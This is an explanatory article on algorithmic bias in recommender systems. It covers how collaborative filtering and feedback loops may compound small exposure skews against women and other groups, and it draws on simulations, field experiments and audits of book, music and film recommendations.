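# Algorithmic Bias in Recommendation as a Cumulative Social Harm

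## How recommenders choose, and the kinds of harm they can do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as songs or films, for each user from a large catalogue. Music and video services, online bookshops and social platforms all use them, and they now do much of the selecting that radio programmers, critics and shop assistants once did. Algorithmic bias in recommendation is the tendency of such a system to systematically favour some works or creators over others, for instance men over women, or English-language films over films in other languages. Most research on the subject is about whether particular users get poor lists or particular creators get too few listeners. A smaller body of research is about whether the combined effect of slight biases, repeated over millions of users and many years, helps to reproduce racism, sexism and the neglect of non-Western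 work across society.

### Predicting a choice from other people's choices

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which uses what other people have chosen to predict what one person will choose. Suppose a music service has five listeners and five songs, and a tick marks each song that a listener has played. Men recorded Songs 1, 2 and 3, and women recorded Songs 4 and 5.

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Song 5 |
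|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Cleo | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Dev | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Eve | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

The service has two slots to fill for Ana, so it compares her row with the others. Ben, Cleo and Dev each share one song with her, so each gets one vote on the songs she has not played. Eve shares none and gets no vote. Song 3 gets two votes, Song 4 gets one and Song 5 gets none, so the service offers Ana Song 3 first and Song 4 second, and does not offer her Song 5. Songs 3 and 4 have the same number of plays overall, but Song 4 ranks lower because one of its two listeners, Eve, shares no songs with Ana, who has so far played only songs by men.

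This table doesn't include the gender of musicians or users, and the method doesn't need either. The audit *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) found that accounts with female-coded profiles received a higher proportion of political content than male-coded ones, although the two sets had not differed in their earlier political viewing. It suggests collaborative filtering as a possible mechanism.

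Real services now do much more than count votes. *Beyond Pipelines* (2026) describes two other standard approaches: content-based filtering, which uses item attributes and the user's profile, and hybrids, which combine both kinds of data. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) ranks items with a large language model. But most such systems still learn a great deal from recorded behaviour, and language models add a bias of their own. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, lists popularity bias among the known problems, meaning that a language model tends to favour the items its training text mentions most often.

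Recommenders usually aim at personalisation, which means choosing items to fit the preferences that a system infers for one user. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* describes the ideal track for such a system as the one that would most satisfy a specific listener in a specific context. The system judges satisfaction from explicit ratings or from logged behaviour such as streams and skips. Services have commercial reasons to personalise, since a more satisfied listener stays longer and hears more advertisements on a service that sells them, or renews on a subscription service.

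Engineers then normally use an average to decide which of two systems personalises better. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, describe how engineers run each system on a set of test users, score every list against what the user is known to have liked or chosen, and take the mean. The mean gives one number per system, is statistically well behaved, and lets a team declare a winner. But it treats users as interchangeable, leaves out the people who make the items, and reduces time to a snapshot or a single averaged period.

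A service with a million listeners could replace one song by a woman in each listener's list with a song by a man that the listener enjoys exactly as much. Average satisfaction would stay the same, but women would lose a million placements.

### Exposure, skew and the choice of a reference

Satisfaction does not capture that loss, so researchers usually measure exposure, the attention that an item or a group of creators can expect from its place in users' lists. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the item at position *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1). First place counts 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. An item's exposure is the sum of its weights over all users' lists. An individual creator's exposure is the average over their catalogue, so a musician does not score higher merely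 for having released more songs.

A group's share of exposure is its part of the total weight. In Ana's list of two, the song by a woman holds 0.63 out of 1.63, or 39%. Whether that is too little depends on the reference share it is compared with, and several are reasonable. Skew is the difference between a group's share of exposure and the chosen reference share. Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022) use four references in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, which includes an example from MovieLens, an old research dataset of about a million film ratings. Women directed 10% of the films in the catalogue, and those films drew 7% of users' interactions. A standard recommender trained on the data gave these films about 5% of the exposure.

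| Reference share | Ana's list (women's exposure: 39%) | MovieLens (women's exposure: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the catalogue | 40%, so 1 point under | 10%, so 5 points under |
| Share of everyone's past choices | 30%, so 9 points over | 7%, so 2 points under |
| Equal shares for men and women | 50%, so 11 points under | 50%, so 45 points under |
| The user's own past choices | 0%, so 39 points over | Differs from user to user |

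Depending on the reference used, Ana's list can be correctly calculated as biased against women, biased in their favour or very nearly neutral. The MovieLens case is less ambiguous, since women fall short on all three references that apply to the whole population of users, but the shortfall still ranges from 2 to 45 points.

Each reference implies a different view of what a recommender owes people. Comparing exposure with past choices tests only whether the system adds distortion of its own, which means accepting whatever shaped those choices, including earlier promotion and prejudice. The catalogue is a more demanding standard, but using it means accepting the decisions of labels and studios about whom to sign. A reference drawn from the general population doesn't depend on the industry's decisions. It would give men and women roughly equal shares of exposure, while an ethnic group that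 makes up a twentieth of a country would get about a twentieth. Equal shares between that group and everyone else would be a strange target.

In music, the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Women held 36.1% of artist spots on the 2025 year-end Billboard Hot 100, according to the USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Popular Music Still Shuts Out Women as Artists, Songwriters & Producers*. They make up 29.7% of the creators on the rosters of more than 500 labels, publishers, managers and agencies, according to the index covered in ArtistDirect's *Musics Gender Parity Index Reveals Women Hold Less Than 30% of Industry* (2026). A streaming service that gave women 30% of its exposure would roughly match their share of the rosters, but would fall six points short of their share of the chart and about twenty points short of their share of the population.

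*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) sets equal exposure for every provider as its target, and treats that choice as dependent on the application and the platform's objectives. Li and colleagues point out that the same systems can rank differently on fairness under different targets. They also warn that a method can equalize exposure between two groups while a few stars in each group take most of it. So a claim of bias can't be checked without a stated target, and women's total share of exposure may look right even when most women in the catalogue go unheard.

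### What is lost, and who loses it

Measuring a skew in recommendations does not establish whether it harms anyone. If a recommender rarely offers music by women, its users have less chance to discover that music, and the women who make it lose listeners. Over the years, the wider public may also come to think of music as men's work.

The musicians lose opportunity and income. This is called allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of opportunities or resources. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks on algorithmic harm and divided allocative harm into loss of opportunity and economic loss. The standard examples are housing, jobs and credit. For a working musician, a place in a playlist is much the same sort of good, though it may look trivial by comparison. *Aligning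 Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) counts reduced streams, clicks and revenue as economic harm to creators outside the mainstream.

The change in the public's idea of music is a representational harm, which a system causes when it stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group and so lowers the group's standing. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to work by Solon Barocas and others in 2017. The paper studies software that labels photographs, where the harm is often visible in a single output, such as the label "nurse" on a picture of a female doctor. Recommendation is harder to judge because each list may be inoffensive. The relevant harm there is erasure, which Shelby and colleagues extend from image labels to any case in which people or works associated with a group are systematically absent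 or under-represented.

Researchers disagree about what counts as representational harm. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* also applies the term when a system suppresses creators' voices, which makes the creators the victims. Katzman and colleagues maintain that representational harms are harms to a group's standing, not to specific individuals. Such harms therefore affect every member of the group, including, in the running example, women who have never recorded a song. This narrower sense is more useful for a question about culture because it separates lost income from lost standing. Logs and royalty statements can show lost income, but showing lost standing requires finding out what people believe.

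Harms also differ in whose interest they damage. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and distinguishes three kinds. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms over the members of a group. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large, beyond the interests of particular people. Smuha's example is a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour. It wrongs the person it misidentifies and wrongs people of colour collectively. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system sets back that interest too.

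In the music case, each musician who loses an audience to an unfair skew suffers an individual harm, and the musicians together suffer a collective one. If the public comes to regard music as men's work, the harm is societal and reaches even people who have never opened the app. A listener may be perfectly content because she doesn't know which songs she has missed that she might have liked. Smuha describes two difficulties here. The knowledge gap problem is that people can't contest what they can't see, and the threshold problem is that a loss may be too small to be worth contesting. Smuha's remedies borrow from environmental law, where the same difficulties arise. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) reports that the Italian listeners it studied had limited awareness of gender disparities in recommendation, which suggests that the knowledge gap is real.

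This fits the pattern of a cumulative harm, which many events produce together although each may be too small to count as a harm. But Smuha's definition also requires the harm to be "wrongful", and that still has to be shown. A sceptic can accept that the public's picture of music has shifted and reply that it shifted through millions of free choices, which no one had a duty to steer.

### The claim about populations

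The best-known statement of the cumulative view comes from the computer scientists Andres Ferraro and Fernando Diaz and the media scholars Gustavo Ferreira and Georgina Born. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics have exposed bias in recommenders and engineers have responded with corrections "at the level of individual users", while the effects build up across populations. The biases it names are racism, sexism and the neglect of non-Western content. A longer version, *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), explains more clearly how recommenders differ from the publishers, gallerists and impresarios who have selected culture for audiences for centuries. Recommenders select automatically, on a scale of billions of recommendations, and their influence compounds over time and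 across populations, cultures and regions. The journal version is *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content to Strengthen Cultural Citizenship* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024).

The claim needs the word "mainly". *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, from the same group, acknowledges that the field already looks at whole populations in three ways: measuring how much exposure creators from different demographic groups get across all recommendations, barring some content for everyone, and studying the promotion of popular items, usually as a fault to correct.

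Even with that concession, the argument depends on several empirical claims, and it would be weaker if any of them failed. The first is that recommenders amplify skew. If recommendations shape choices and those choices train the next round of recommendations, a small skew may grow, but it may also stay the same or fade. The second is that the skew exists, which someone has to measure on real services, against a named reference, for women, for racial minorities and for work from outside the West. The third is that skewed exposure changes what people believe. People can hear little music by women and still not conclude that music is for men, and exposure figures alone can't show whether they have drawn that conclusion.

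The remaining link is the failure of user-level correction. There is at least some reason to expect it, because metrics calculated for each user can move in the opposite direction from metrics calculated across all users. In simulated online shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that as people followed recommendations more, each person's purchases became more varied while variety across the whole population fell sharply. Totals can also hide differences between users. Suppose women receive 30% of all exposure on a service. Every listener may hear women 30% of the time, or 30% of listeners may hear only women while the rest hear none. The total and the average over users are the same in both cases. Ferraro and colleagues propose a metric called commonality that is meant to distinguish them.

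## How feedback turns small skews into population-wide ones

A recommender's suggestions this month become part of the data it learns from next month. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and it is the main reason to expect a slight skew to grow over the years. Whether the skew grows depends on how far the recommendations depart from past listening, how many people follow them, and whether those people's own tastes stay the same.

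### Once round the loop

The loop starts with a log of who played what. The system learns patterns from the log and uses them to give each listener a ranked list. Listeners choose partly from the list and partly on their own. The service adds their choices to the log, retrains the system on the updated log, and repeats the cycle.

Suppose the recommender runs once for the five listeners in the earlier table, and each plays their top recommendation. Ana gets Song 3, as before. By the same voting rule, Ben and Eve get Song 1, and Dev gets Song 2. Cleo's three candidates tie with one vote each, so suppose she gets Song 2. All five new plays are of songs by men, so women's share of the log falls from 30% (3 of 10 plays) to 20% (3 of 15). Ana, Ben and Dev started with different histories and now have identical ones. The next round would raise women's share, because those three have already played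 every song by men, but listeners would not run out in a catalogue of millions.

A skew can enter at any stage. Radio play, marketing or prejudice may make the log lopsided before a recommender uses it, and training may exaggerate any skew in the log. People can't choose what they never see, and they mostly choose from the top of the list. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how uneven data lead to biased results, which change what people see and pick and so make the data more uneven. When people copy the majority, they make the log more lopsided even without a recommender.

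Some feedback loops can produce a skew that was not in the starting data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a sampling loop, in which a system has too little data about some part of the population and so works badly for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated such a loop with two groups of users. One group ended up as 8.9% of the platform's users, although the starting data had not under-represented it.

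Old data slow the growth of a skew. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) calculate how fast a log of plays shifts towards popular items. If recommended items are more popular than logged ones by an amount θ, and the service adds K new plays to a log of D, the average popularity in the log rises by Kθ/(D + K). With ten old plays for every new one, the rise is only θ/11. Engineers can also deliberately weaken the loop. In *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, Dunivin and Smaldino (2025) suggest that academic search engines give popularity less weight or add random noise to it, so that an early lead doesn't automatically grow.

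### The arithmetic of a small skew

A simple formula shows how these forces combine. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real service.

Suppose women receive a share *s* of all listening. The system recommends their music at slightly less than that, (1 − *b*)*s*, where *b* is the proportional shortfall. Listeners follow recommendations with probability η, known as the adoption rate. The rest of the time they follow their original taste, which would give women a share *s*₀. Then:

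next share = η(1 − *b*)*s* + (1 − η)*s*₀

Let women start with 25% of listening, which is also their share under people's original taste, and let *b* be 10% and η be 0.8. The system recommends women's music 22.5% of the time. Four-fifths of listening follows the system and contributes 18 points, and the other fifth contributes 5, so women's share falls to 23%. In the second round the system starts from 23% instead of 25%, and the share falls again, to 21.6%. Each fall is 72% as large as the one before, so the falls peter out. The share settles where the next share equals the current one:

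final share = (1 − η)*s*₀ / (1 − η(1 − *b*))

With these numbers, that is about 17.9%. The table gives the path for this case and for three others.

| Women's share of listening, starting from 25% | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 24 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of choices follow recommendations | 23.8% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 80% follow recommendations | 23.0% | 19.2% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
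| All follow recommendations | 22.5% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 80% follow, and taste itself shifts | 23.0% | 18.8% | 16.2% | 11.5% | 0% |

If the service had trained its system only once, the share in the second row would have stayed at 23%. Retraining increases the loss from 2 points to 7. But when only half of choices follow recommendations, the final loss is little more than 2 points, because people's independent choices keep moving the log back towards 25%.

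A shortfall of 10% is a reasonable assumption. In the MovieLens data that Marras and colleagues used, the shortfall for films by women, measured against past choices, was nearly 30%. The adoption rate is harder to estimate. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) cites estimates from 2008 that recommendations produced 60% of choices on Netflix and nearly 35% of sales at Amazon. With *b* still at 10%, those rates would give final shares of 21.7% and 23.7%. The estimates are old, and they probably overstate influence, since people would have found some of those films and products anyway. But services that play the next item automatically leave less room for independent choice.

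In this formula, feedback only magnifies a tilt the system already has, in either direction. If *b* is zero, women's share stays at 25% at every adoption rate, however often the service retrains. If the system over-recommends women's music by 10%, their share rises to almost 42%. Showing cumulative harm therefore requires evidence that the tilt exists and persists.

The last row of the table lets people's taste change, moving it a tenth of the way each round towards what they have just heard. The share no longer settles above zero, because the taste that kept it there is also declining. The share falls slowly, and for the first few rounds the row looks much like the one for fixed taste.

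Whether taste is fixed or shifting matters most when someone tries to undo the skew. If taste is fixed, removing the shortfall should bring women's share back to 25%. If taste shifts, removing it after 24 rounds leaves the share at about 14%, because people have come to prefer what they were given. An auditor who compared exposure with people's current choices would then find no skew.

### What the early simulations found

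Almost nobody outside the companies can run a real feedback loop for years, so researchers have mostly simulated it. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) contains a precursor of the formula above. In its model, customers choose between a white product and a black one, and the system always recommends whichever is ahead. This rule is much harsher than a 10% shortfall, and it makes the outcome depend partly on luck. Suppose customers left to themselves would buy white 70% of the time, and they accept half of the recommendations. In about 73% of runs, white ends up with 85% of sales. In the rest, early purchases put black ahead, the system recommends it, and white ends up with 35%. A product that most people would not have chosen can therefore hold a majority of the market permanently.

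Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products with working recommenders to see how individual and collective diversity changed. Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes. Collective diversity is how evenly consumption spreads over the whole catalogue. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few take nearly all the sales. A standard collaborative filter raised the Gini from 0.72 to 0.81, and customers bought fewer different products. A second version, which gave less weight to products that were popular with everyone, raised the average number of different products each customer bought from 1.67 to 1.83. The Gini still rose slightly, to 0.74, because customers were discovering the same products as each other, even though those products were new to them.

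The result depended on what the recommenders were compared with. When they replaced a best-seller list in the simulated shop, which had produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, both made sales less concentrated. For music, a fair comparison might be with chart radio, and a recommender could easily concentrate listening less than radio does.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated the effect of retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed, and measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user. Their benchmark was an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true preferences. When they trained the systems only once, users became slightly more alike than under the benchmark, then drifted back to it. When they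 retrained at every step, users grew more alike than their preferences warranted under every system except random recommendation, without becoming more satisfied. The users who benefited least from the system had generally converged the most.

Because preferences were fixed by design, only behaviour converged. People's logged behaviour can therefore become more uniform while their tastes stay as varied as before. This makes the harm easier to repair, but it also means that logs are poor evidence of what people have come to like.

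Mansoury and colleagues examined whose taste users converge on. They used MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people, including 4,331 men, who had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users received a list of recommended films and picked from it, favouring those near the top, and the pick was added to their profile. All three algorithms recommended increasingly popular films, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank. Men's and women's profiles became more alike, mainly because women's changed. The genre mix in women's profiles moved further from its starting point than men's did, and it shifted towards the whole population's initial mix, which men's ratings dominated.

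These women are viewers, not directors, so the result is about whose preferences the system serves. It still shows how a majority's taste can become everybody's recorded taste. The paper notes that its simulation changes the system's representation of users' preferences, not their intrinsic preferences. Caution is also needed because every film added to a profile came from a recommendation. This amounts to an adoption rate of 100%, the only setting at which the formula has no floor. The paper's mathematical argument that popularity keeps rising also depends on the assumption that recommendations are always more popular than the log, which the simulation supports for three algorithms on one dataset.

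### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to fix such weaknesses. Its simulated users can follow the system or not, with an adoption rate that ranges from 0 to 1. When users follow the system, they pick from a list of 20 items and are more likely to choose higher-scoring ones. Otherwise, they pick from a personal set of candidates made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items from their own history and 20% random items they have never tried.

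The simulation starts from real purchase and listening records. The Amazon data cover purchases from 2018 to 2020 by American customers who volunteered their histories, with 1,021 users and 1,448 items after filtering. The Last.fm data cover listening from 2006 to 2008, with 366 users and 9,254 artists. The recommenders are trained and tested on the first six months of each dataset. The simulation then runs for 24 monthly epochs, with users as active each day as they were in reality, and the system is retrained at the end of every month. The experiments cover eight recommenders, with five runs of each configuration.

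The study used two Gini coefficients to measure diversity. The collective coefficient measures how unevenly total consumption is spread across the catalogue. The individual coefficient measures how unevenly a user's consumption is spread across the items that user has tried, averaged over users. A higher value of either means less diversity.

On Amazon, purchases were generally more concentrated when users relied more on recommendations. With the SpectralCF model, the collective Gini at the end of the two years was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In a sample of items, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while every other item sold less, in one case 86% less. With three of the eight models, users' purchases overlapped more than twice as much at full adoption as at no adoption.

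On Last.fm, by contrast, the collective Gini changed little with the adoption rate, and for most models it peaked at intermediate rates. Overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most. The top tracks gained plays, but almost all the additional plays came from people who already listened to those tracks. The paper attributes this contrast partly to sparse data, since a few hundred listeners spread over thousands of artists have little in common to begin with.

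The choice of recommender also made a large difference, and the paper's accuracy tests suggest that this was because some models recommended a narrow range of items from the start. Concentration on Amazon rose most steeply with SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. Before the loop began, each of these three recommended only 2% to 7% of the catalogue across all users, while each of the other five recommended at least 39%. SGL, the most accurate of the eight on Amazon, recommended 71%, so high accuracy did not require a narrow range. The results differed widely even though the structure of ranking and feedback was the same for all eight models, which qualifies the claim in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that problems such as unequal exposure come from this structure rather than from the type of model.

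The paper's main claim is that individual diversity falls over time. Barlacchi and colleagues followed users month by month and found this decline at every adoption rate, on both datasets and with every model. At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates still generally had more varied consumption than other users, especially on Last.fm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, a forerunner of this work, had also found this old paradox, in which individuals broaden while the population narrows. Following recommendations gave users a more varied starting point, but they then narrowed in much the same way as everyone else.

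This finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because if diversity falls at every adoption rate, including zero, recommendations can't be the whole cause. Simulated users who choose for themselves take most of their candidates from their own past and from what is already popular, and those habits would narrow anyone's consumption. The individual Gini also measures evenness, not range, so a listener who plays only five artists equally often scores as more diverse than one who explores 500 but has a few favourites.

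Concentration rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and the paper concludes that the system approaches saturation rather than diverging indefinitely. The formula predicts this when some choices stay independent. Part of the slowdown comes from the measure itself, because a Gini coefficient can't exceed 1 and a system at 0.95 has little room left to rise. Saturation isn't necessarily reassuring, since women's share in the illustration settles at 17.9% and stays there for as long as the system is in place.

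### How far this holds on real platforms

Simulations can cover years and repeat the same history with one thing changed. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and warned that simulations rest on strong assumptions and are poor at revealing effects that nobody expected. So it matters whether real users of real recommenders show the same pattern.

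Even a single pass through a recommender system can amplify a skew toward popular items. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) compared the popularity of what people had consumed with the popularity of what two standard algorithms recommended to them. For the MovieLens users least interested in popular films, one algorithm's recommendations were on average 64% more popular than the films in their profiles, compared with 20% for the users most interested in popular films. In the music data, recommendations were also more popular than past listening, but the least mainstream listeners got the smallest increase. The study measured the skew once, on stored data, so it can't show whether the skew compounds.

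Lee and Hosanagar analysed the best test on a working site. For two weeks in August 2013, a large North American retailer randomly divided 1.1 million visitors to its Canadian website into groups. Most saw no recommendations. About 12% saw a panel of items that other buyers of the product had also bought, and another 11% saw a panel based on what people had viewed. Both panels made sales more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share from 10% to 14.5%. Individual shoppers did not consistently buy a narrower range of products. Niche products sold more than they would have without the panels, but popular ones gained more, so the niche share of the market fell.

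That last result makes harm harder to assess. A musician in the same position would have more listeners than before but a smaller share of the audience. If the service pays by the play and total listening grows, her income might rise even as her kind of music became a smaller part of what the public hears. She could be better off in allocative terms while her group was worse off in representational terms.

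The experiment confirms the concentrating effect but provides little evidence about the feedback loop. It lasted two weeks, and the systems retrained every three days on data from the whole site, where more than three-quarters of visitors had seen no recommendations. Those visitors' independent choices diluted the panels' effect on the training data. Most visitors came only once and most buyers bought a single item, so changes in individual diversity would have been hard to detect.

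A later experiment on Spotify found the opposite pattern. In the experiment, reported in Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, some users got podcast recommendations based on their music history, and others got the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. Personalisation made each person's podcast listening less varied but increased variety across the population. The two experiments are compatible, because the retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared them with a popularity list. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop had shown the same reversal at the population level. Whether recommenders concentrate culture therefore depends on what they replaced.

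The Spotify experiment is also evidence about whether taste shifts. Streams changed in parts of the app that the experiment didn't directly touch, which suggests that recommendations affect what people later seek out, so *s*₀ in the formula may not be fixed. The cause could be habit or knowing that a podcast exists, neither of which is quite the same as a change in taste. But habit, awareness or a change in taste would each weaken the pull back towards the original share.

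Pappalardo and colleagues point out that users in an experiment's control group never fully escape the recommender's influence, because they respond to the choices of people who see its recommendations. If a listener sends a recommended song to a friend in the control group, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Comparing the two groups is therefore most likely to miss the effects that spread furthest through a population.

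Most of this evidence is about popular and unpopular items, regardless of who made them. Concentration reduces women's exposure only where women have less than their share of the hits. In American music they may have more than their share, since women made up a larger share of the 2025 chart than of industry rosters, although the comparison is loose because the two shares count different groups of people. A tilt towards hits could therefore raise women's exposure relative to the rosters. Only simulations and audits that record artists' gender can show whether it raises or lowers women's exposure.

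## What has been measured for women and for racial minorities

Researchers have measured women's share of recommendations for books, music and films, usually by running standard algorithms on public records of what people read, played or watched. In most of these tests, the algorithms roughly reproduce the skew already in people's choices. Some raise women's share a little and others lower it. There is much less evidence on race, and little of it concerns the exposure of authors, musicians or film-makers.

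### Books by women

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) linked the reading histories of Amazon, BookCrossing and Goodreads users to library records of authors' gender. In a 2019 preprint, they report that women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue for which they could find the author's gender. Books by women made up a larger share of the average user's history: 39% on Amazon, 41% on BookCrossing and 45% on Goodreads.

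Ekstrand and Kluver sampled 1,000 users each from Goodreads, BookCrossing and Amazon, and produced 50 recommendations for each user with four kinds of collaborative filter. Compared with users' own histories, the share of books by women was higher in five of the twelve combinations of site and algorithm and lower in seven, always by less than five percentage points. No algorithm was consistently better for women. The item-based filter, which looks for books with similar readers, gave women the largest share of the four on Goodreads and BookCrossing but the smallest on Amazon.

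The results were worse when the algorithms learned from star ratings instead of records of what people had read. Women's share then fell in six of the seven usable tests, in one case by almost nine points. But the algorithm that produced that drop was nearly useless at predicting what people would read, so a bookshop would have little reason to use it.

All of these lists over-represent women relative to the library catalogue but under-represent them relative to equal shares. The study includes no judgment on which comparison is right. It counts every book in a list equally, whatever its position, and no readers saw the lists.

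Recommendations varied widely between readers, which the averages don't show. When the algorithms learned from reading records, they generally recommended more books by women to people who had read more of them, and mostly books by men to people who had read mostly men. Pushing each list towards an equal balance of women and men reduced accuracy by 2% to 8% in these tests.

### Recommended and self-chosen music

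*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) used 30 days of streams from April 2020 to compare the music Spotify recommended to listeners with the music they sought out themselves, for example by searching. Women and mixed-gender groups performed 23.55% of the recommended music and 21.75% of the music listeners sought out.

Recommended listening was therefore slightly less skewed than self-chosen listening. The algorithms weren't necessarily the cause, because playlists compiled by human editors also counted as recommendations. The self-chosen music also included some past recommendations, because it counted songs that listeners played from their own libraries, wherever they had first heard them.

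Genre made a much larger difference. In rap and hip-hop, 95% of streams had only male performers, while about 40% of pop streams included a woman. A listener who moves from pop to rap will probably hear far fewer women even if the recommender ignores gender.

The study also followed 200,000 American subscribers for 28 days in 2018. Those who heard more women in algorithmic playlists also chose more women for themselves, even after adjusting for age, gender and favourite genre. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) cites this as a field study in which recommending more music by women led people to seek out more of it, but the original paper states that its results are not causal. Both kinds of listening took place in the same four weeks, and algorithmic playlists are based partly on what people choose, so a prior taste for women's music could explain both.

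Epps-Darling and colleagues labelled 1,330 artists by hand, from beginners to superstars. Women were more common among beginners than in the middle ranks, and solo women became more common again at the very top. They cite an earlier study that found too little evidence to blame Spotify for women's low share of streams, and found that some playlists favoured women. Part of the skew may therefore arise before recommendation, from differences in who gets to make music and who receives support early in their career.

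### Where the first woman appears

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, began by interviewing nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians generally opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all of them thought services should promote music by women. They wanted the change to be gradual, because listeners might otherwise resent it.

The researchers then trained a widely used collaborative filter on the histories of about 112,000 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people play. Women made up 25.44% of the artists it recommended and 25.26% of users' past listening, so the algorithm reproduced the imbalance almost exactly. When it recommended individual tracks, women's share was 28.99%, more than three percentage points above their share of past listening. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) likewise concludes that collaborative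 filters pass on the gender bias in their data.

The order of the lists looked much worse for women. Users had to pass nearly seven artists on average to reach the first woman, but fewer than one to reach the first man. In random lists they would have passed 3.3 artists to reach a woman and 0.3 to reach a man.

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer treat this as unequal exposure. A lower ranking for women cannot fully explain it, because the first man would then appear sooner than in a random list, and he appears later, after 0.6 artists instead of 0.3. Both the first woman and the first man could appear late if women were concentrated in certain listeners' lists, with many near the top of some lists and hardly any in many others. A total that matches past listening can hide this, as in the earlier example of a service where 30% of listeners hear only women.

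The study also tested a recommender that offered everyone the most popular items. It gave women 32% of artist recommendations and 67% of track recommendations, so recommending more hits would have raised women's share on Last.fm. But few women would have benefited, because the popularity recommender offered only 336 different artists across all users' top tens, compared with 15,194 for the collaborative filter.

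The table compares women's share of recommendations with their share of what people chose. The book rows cover the four algorithms trained on reading records, and the film row comes from the earlier MovieLens example.

| Data | Women's share of people's choices | Women's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 39.4% | 36.5% to 40.1% |
| BookCrossing books | 41.0% | 39.3% to 45.4% |
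| Goodreads books | 44.8% | 42.2% to 49.1% |
| Last.fm artists | 25.3% | 25.4% |
| Last.fm tracks | 25.3% | 29.0% |
| Spotify streams, including mixed groups | 21.8% | 23.6% |
| MovieLens films | 7% | 5% |

Only the film data show a large proportional loss. In the feedback formula, the skew grows only if there is a persistent shortfall, *b*. For Last.fm artists *b* is almost zero, and for tracks it is negative, so feedback would preserve or raise women's share. For books it ranges from a shortfall of 7% to a surplus of 11%, depending on the site and the algorithm. These figures support the claim that recommenders mostly preserve the skew against women, but not the stronger claim that they generally amplify it.

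### Moving men down the list

*Break the Loop* proposes a correction that moves every male artist down the recommendation list by a fixed number of places. With a shift of seven, a man in first place drops to eighth, and any woman in the first seven places moves ahead of him. Since users typically passed nearly seven artists before reaching a woman, a shift of about seven is enough to even out who appears first.

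The researchers simulated 20 rounds of feedback. In each round, every user listened to the top ten artists on their list, and the system retrained on the result. With a shift of seven, women's share of recommendations rose to almost 2 points above their original share of listening. With a shift of 20, it rose by more than 6 points. Even then, women were well short of the equal shares that some of the musicians wanted, and a list that opened with a woman could still consist mostly of men.

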